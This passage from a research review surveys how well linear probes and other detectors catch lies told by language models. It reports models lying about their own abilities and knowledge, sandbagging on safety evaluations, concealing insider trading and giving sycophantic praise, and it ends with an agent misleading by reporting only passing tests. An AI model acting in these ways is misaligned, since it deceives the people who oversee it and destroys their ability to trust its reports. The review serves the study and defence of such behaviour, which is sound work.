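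Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In the study by Azizian and colleagues, ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 35%. Probes that looked unrelated by angle in that study, or in *Correctness Is a Direction*, may therefore have had more in common than they appeared to. The transfer failures Azizian and colleagues measured are unaffected, because they don't depend on any measure of similarity.

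Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the close fit to future work, but the formula explains part of it. The measure divides the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data by the product of their standard deviations, so it is the correlation between the two sets of scores. One of the probes was trained on the test subject and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well.

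The similarity measure can't predict transfer to a subject that has no labelled statements, because calculating it requires a probe trained on such statements. If researchers have those labels, they can test transfer directly.

### Are the general directions really general?

Ying and colleagues looked for directions that differ in how generally they apply. They trained a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left, repeating this several times. Each of the first five directions worked well across the datasets. The first one's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test involving insider trading.

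After removing these directions and others shared by smaller groups of datasets, the researchers trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes still worked on their own dataset but were close to chance on the others. In a separate experiment, they erased the information that predicted one kind of truth. Probes trained on another kind then failed on the erased kind and sometimes on others, but still worked on the rest. This is good evidence for directions that only some kinds of truth share.

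The evidence for a fully general direction is weaker. Good transfer among the five kinds of truth suggests that they share something. For sycophantic lies, however, the evidence depends on the jointly trained probe, which had sycophantic lies in its training data. Like the direction (1, 1) above, that probe could be a sum of separate directions for separate tasks. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones. For lie detection, they recommend training on data that is as varied as possible and expecting that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

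An intervention on Llama-8B fits that suggestion. The researchers shifted the model's activations along different truth directions and measured how much more probability it gave to correct answers to factual questions than to incorrect ones. Directions specific to one dataset raised the ratio of correct to incorrect probability by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects were small and mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favoured. A general direction could be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't rely on it.

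The study covers a wide range of subjects but almost no controversy. The researchers asked Gemini for empirical claims that were "simple and uncontroversial", widely known and easy to verify, and they removed ambiguous statements from the generated sets by hand. They describe the ethical examples as behaviour "generally recognized as ethical". Few people would object to one of these, telling a jury the truth, so it can't show whether a probe tracks moral truth or popular moral opinion. Good transfer from geography to the jury example gives no reason to trust a probe's score on a disputed ethical question, such as whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end their life.

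## Do probes trained on simple facts detect lies?

To detect lies, a probe has to judge a model's own statements. Some of these are about the world, but many of the ones that matter for safety are about the model, such as "I ran every test and they all passed", "I have no aim except to help you", and "I think your plan is excellent". These can't be checked in an atlas or dictionary. Whether the first is a lie depends on what the model believes it did, the second on what it believes about its aims, and the third on its opinion of the plan.

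| | Simple-fact dataset | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the statement | Researchers, usually from a table of facts | The model, in reply to someone |
| Subject | Cities, words, chemical symbols | Anything, including the model's actions, aims and opinions |
| What the probe should flag | False statements | Statements that contradict the model's belief |
| Source of the label | A reference work | Evidence about what the model believes |
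| Surrounding text | None, or a neutral request | Instructions, a role, a user with wishes |
| Does the context call for a false answer? | No | Often |

A lie detector should track what the model believes, because a probe that tracked truth perfectly would flag honest mistakes as lies. People who train a lie detector on simple facts hope that it learns belief, and that what it learns still applies when the model has a reason to say something it doesn't believe. Smith and colleagues note that machine learning methods trained in simple settings have often worked in complex ones, but say that only clear examples of complex deception could confirm this for lie detectors, and that researchers lack such examples.

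### Plain facts under honest and dishonest instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect realistic deception with a probe trained on simple facts. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team took simple factual statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and inserted each one as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a logistic regression probe to tell which instruction the model had received.

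The probe's input excluded the last five tokens of each statement. It might include "The blue whale is the" but not whether the next word was "largest" or "smallest". Since the same words appeared under both instructions, the probe could not succeed by detecting truth. Unlike a truth probe, it is trained on labels that record the instruction, which changes while the facts stay the same.

The probe did well on much more realistic tests, including scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Jayabahu (2026) reports in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the probe's AUROCs on strategic deception ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

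The probe is less reliable with a fixed threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by the average of its token scores. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive replies it caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

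Natarajan and colleagues used the same recipe on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model is instructed to convince the user of something false, but 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. On MASK questions, which pressure a model to contradict facts it otherwise gets right, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

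They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens to see which choices mattered. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of facts for 2.5%. This suggests that the particular facts hardly matter for this kind of probe. But all 12 sets consisted of plain factual statements, so the experiment can't show whether the same is true of disputed claims or statements about the model itself.

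Rewording the instructions helped somewhat. With the same facts, instructions about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697, but the researchers picked that wording after seeing the results. The best single wording, chosen in advance on separate data, raised the average score across all ten datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721.

In one of the original probe's errors, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

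### Fifteen personas who deny the facts

von Klinski and colleagues built a larger test of probes under role-play. They used 15 personas in three groups: people who exist today, such as a flat-earther; characters from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and historical figures, such as a medieval physician. The prompts described the persona but did not tell it how to answer. Three models answered each of 1,486 yes-or-no questions once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, which produced 8,916 answers. Asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, the assistant said that it was real and the conspiracy theorist said that the government had faked it.

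The researchers count the second answer as a lie because it contradicts the model's default belief. It may not be a lie under Fallis's definition, just as an actor's line isn't. They justify their choice on safety grounds, since the user is equally misinformed whatever the model's reason for the answer. The experiment therefore tests whether probes detect falsehoods that the model could have corrected, which is not quite the same as detecting lies.

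In this first version of the test, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising the prompt. In a second version, both answers follow the persona prompt, so only the answers differ. The true answer is then out of character, and the model would be unlikely to give it.

They also built three tests in which truth always conflicts with one possible confound:

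- **Likelihood:** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. The next wrong answer is then far more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the reply free to agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer is "[11]", which follows it. Half of the examples demand round brackets instead, so the shape of the bracket is no clue.

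They evaluated eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one of their own. These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B:

| What the probe learned from | Persona answers | Both answers after persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts about cities and Spanish words | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
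| Science facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| A similar set, with a method that needs no labels | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after answers about cities | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
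| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The plain fact probe, built from Marks and Tegmark's statements with and without "not", was only slightly better than guessing on the persona answers. It scored 0.070 on compliance, meaning that in 93% of pairs it ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets above the right answer in the wrong brackets. A probe built from the same facts in chat format, as replies to "Please state a fact", scored 0.899 on the persona answers but only 0.105 on compliance.

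All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on that test. The exception scored 0.956, but it scored only 0.000 on persona belief and 0.196 on persona answers, so its high score on that test isn't evidence that it detects lies well.

Several probes collapsed when both the true and false answers followed the persona prompt, possibly because the true answers were no longer the model's own words in that context. To check this, the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answers are the unfamiliar ones. The average AUROC was 0.798 there, compared with 0.676 after the persona prompt. Unfamiliar text alone therefore can't explain the collapse, and the direction of the conflict between truth and the prompt seems to matter.

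### Why would a fact probe follow compliance?

The plain fact probe responds to whether an answer obeys an instruction, which is odd because its training data contained no instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train chat models to be honest. A false statement then breaks a standing rule, and the model may represent it partly as a violation. If so, every false statement in a simple-fact dataset would also be a violation.

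The earlier two-feature model applies here with compliance in place of common belief. T and a stand for truth, as before. Let C be +1 if the statement complies with what the model is supposed to do and −1 if it doesn't, and let c be the direction along which the model represents compliance:

x = T·a + C·c + noise

On simple facts T and C are equal, so a difference-in-means probe learns a + c. A correct answer that breaks an instruction has T = +1 and C = −1, and its average score is:

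(a + c) · (a − c) = |a|² − |c|²

If the model represents compliance more strongly than truth, the correct answer gets a negative score. The wrong but compliant answer gets a positive score of the same size, so the probe ranks it above the correct one. For example, if a has length 2 and c has length 3, the correct answer scores −5 and the wrong one scores 5.

### The same easy facts with one more contrast

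Like the old probes, the new one is trained on statements about elementary facts. They cover cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, with and without "not", in chat format. The chemical symbols are new, and so are the examples the researchers call forced-opposite questions. In one of them, the model is instructed in the prompt always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The correct answer, "Yes", breaks the instruction, and the model assigns it a very low probability.

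These questions make up a third of the training data. In the two-feature model, the average for correct answers becomes:

⅔(a + c) + ⅓(a − c) = a + ⅓c

If a and c are at right angles, a correct answer that breaks an instruction now scores |a|² − ⅓|c|². With the lengths above, the score rises from −5 to 1, so the probe classifies the answer correctly. The researchers used logistic regression, which can reduce the influence of c further.

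The new probe differs from the plain fact probe in other ways too. It reads the marker that ends the model's turn instead of the last token of the statement. Changing one thing at a time gave these results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Version | Persona answers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.070 |
| Plain facts, end-of-turn marker | 0.900 | 0.164 |
| Chat format, end-of-turn marker | 0.899 | 0.105 |
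| Forced-opposite questions added, cities and Spanish words only | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Chemical symbols added | 0.980 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on persona answers came from reading the activations at a different token. Nearly all the improvement on compliance came from adding the forced-opposite questions, which covered the same subjects. Much of the plain probe's failure was therefore due to where it read the activations and to contrasts missing from its training data. Training on easy facts produced a far better probe once the data included cases where the correct answer went against the instruction.

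The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three confound tests are less impressive than they look, because the training data was designed to separate truth from those confounds. The persona answers are better evidence because the training data contained no personas. The benefit was larger on two other models. On Gemma 4 31B, when both answers followed the persona prompt, the chat-format fact probe had an AUROC of 0.215 and the new probe had 0.988.

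Other confounds probably remain. On the same Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 when both answers came after the persona prompt. The new probe did worst on fictional characters. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, its AUROC on Gemma 3 27B was 0.693 after the persona prompt. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about ours.

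A bigger reservation is that the test questions are also about settled facts with yes-or-no answers, and the researchers discarded any that the assistant got wrong. The results show that a probe trained on easy facts can keep tracking them when the model is playing someone who denies them, but not whether it would catch a false claim such as "I ran every test", because no question was about the model's own actions, aims or opinions.

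### Truth and the prescribed answer

Jayabahu reduces the problem to a two-player game. A prompt tells the model that an access flag is 0 or 1. The model should report the flag correctly if the user is an ally and report the opposite value if the user is a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. A truth probe trained only on these conversations would therefore have the same labels as a probe trained for the prescribed answer, and the two probes would be identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

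In conversations with rivals, the true value and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of A for truth has an AUROC of 1 − A for the prescribed answer. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth at the last layer, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the true value could still be read from them.

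A probe's accuracy on honest conversations doesn't show whether it can detect lies. With Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every ally conversation in the test set correctly, but on the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986.

The second Gemma probe had about twice as many training examples, so the contrast between allies and rivals may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. But the argument about labels doesn't depend on either problem, and it applies to any simple-fact dataset that gives the model no reason to answer falsely. Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model they haven't caught lying. Forced-opposite questions are easier to make because the label comes from an ordinary fact.

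### Lies about the model's own behaviour

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt asks for with lies that come from a model's training. The prompted lies are wrong answers to trivia questions that the model can answer correctly. The trained-in lies are about the model itself. Depending on the model, it denies knowing the user's gender, denies making up academic citations, or denies deliberately doing badly at maths. They also asked questions that the models should answer honestly, such as whether a model knows the user's age.

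Two of their detectors, the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and the Did-You-Lie probe, were trained on simple facts. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on questions about which country a famous city is in. After each answer, the researchers asked "Did you lie?", and the probe read the activation at the model's yes or no. A third detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as replies to 50 unrelated questions, rather than activations. It was trained on school science questions that the model could answer, which are somewhat harder than questions about city locations.

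The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
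| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three probes worked well on prompted lies, and across 31 models they tended to do better on the more capable ones. On trained-in lies they dropped to between 0.50 and 0.65, partly because of where the threshold was set. The first probe still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its threshold no longer separated them. The researchers had set that threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests would count as lies. A language model that judged the lying models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the test used lies selected for having reasoning that revealed them.

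Both the source of the lie and its subject changed in this comparison. To separate the two, the researchers prompted an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret. The probe trained on facts and instructions still scored 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. Evidently, training on the locations of cities was enough for it to detect a prompted lie about a very different subject, and the model's training to lie weakened it. This test used only one base model and one secret, but it is the best evidence here that a probe can transfer from easy facts to lies about what a model knows of its user.

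These tests don't cover insincere opinions. One of the models gives uncritical praise to anyone who seems to work at Anthropic, but the test involves asking the model whether it has this habit, not scoring the praise itself.

### Liars' Bench

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a set of tests that covers lies told for different reasons and about different things. Its labels depend on what the model believes, so it can include subjects that no reference work covers. Cooney and colleagues report that probes like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and the unrelated-questions method both had balanced accuracy near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

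*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several probes on four parts of the Liars' Bench benchmark. The training data was broader than a simple-fact dataset, as it combined examples in the style of the benchmark with 1,000 truthful and deceptive replies from another collection. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic regression probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at layers a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column gives results for a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, using activations from the deeper layer after a follow-up question.

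| Subject of the lie | Example | Earlier layer | Deeper layer | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's identity | It claims to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user | It denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Hazardous science | It picks a wrong answer when the user has a harmful aim | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| The model's own knowledge | It denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

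The last column suggests that the activations usually contain enough information to separate lies from honest replies, but a probe trained on one narrow dataset may rely on cues found only in that dataset. The labels for the hazardous science questions are also unreliable. When Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the answer keys for one set of these replies, it disagreed with 34% of the keys for replies labeled as lies and 13% of the keys for replies labeled as honest.

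The probe's most consistent reversal was on denials of dangerous knowledge, where it rated false denials as more honest than honest replies in about 87% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues note that the original study found an AUROC of 0.12 on the same test with Llama-3.3-70B. They suggest that such denials are entangled with the model's safety training. Compliance could explain the reversal, because developers train chat models to withhold dangerous help, and "I don't know how" is close to the reply the models are trained to give. Running von Klinski and colleagues' new probe on these denials would be a good test of that explanation.

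### Lies that a fact-checker can catch

Most tests of lie detectors still rely on lies about the world. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI took part in a lie-detection contest where the examples provided for developing detectors were mostly short factual lies, such as a wrong atomic number for hydrogen. It trained linear probes mainly on those examples and later tested five probes on a much wider collection of deception datasets. On at least one dataset, each probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

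A small language model given only the conversations did far better than the contest's baseline probes. In EleutherAI's method, this model answered each question itself and then judged whether the suspect model's reply was false or misleading. Its average AUROC was 0.926, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised that only to 0.945.

Another experiment shows why this is weak evidence that a detector can read beliefs. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, that the model doesn't know. The reply is a lie only for the first 60. Three judge models still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a judge could answer the question predicted the lies even better, at about 0.82, because models tend to know the same facts. When the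 denials were about the model itself and had no factual answer to look up, the judges did no better than chance.

A probe might pass a test of factual lies by detecting that a statement is false, without detecting that the model is lying. Lies about a model's aims or actions are a harder test, because there is no outside fact the probe could track instead of the model's belief.

More flexible detectors have similar trouble. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new kinds. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Transfer depended mostly on whether two settings looked alike. For example, training on cases where a model denied an ability helped detect a model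 that played chess badly on purpose. Some failures may come from wrong labels, because a persona can change what the model believes.

EleutherAI also points to a kind of deception that none of these methods target well. During long tasks, an agent can mislead people through what it leaves out or how it presents its results. If an agent runs ten tests and reports only the nine that passed, it has made no false statement, so a probe trained on true and false sentences should find nothing to flag in its report.
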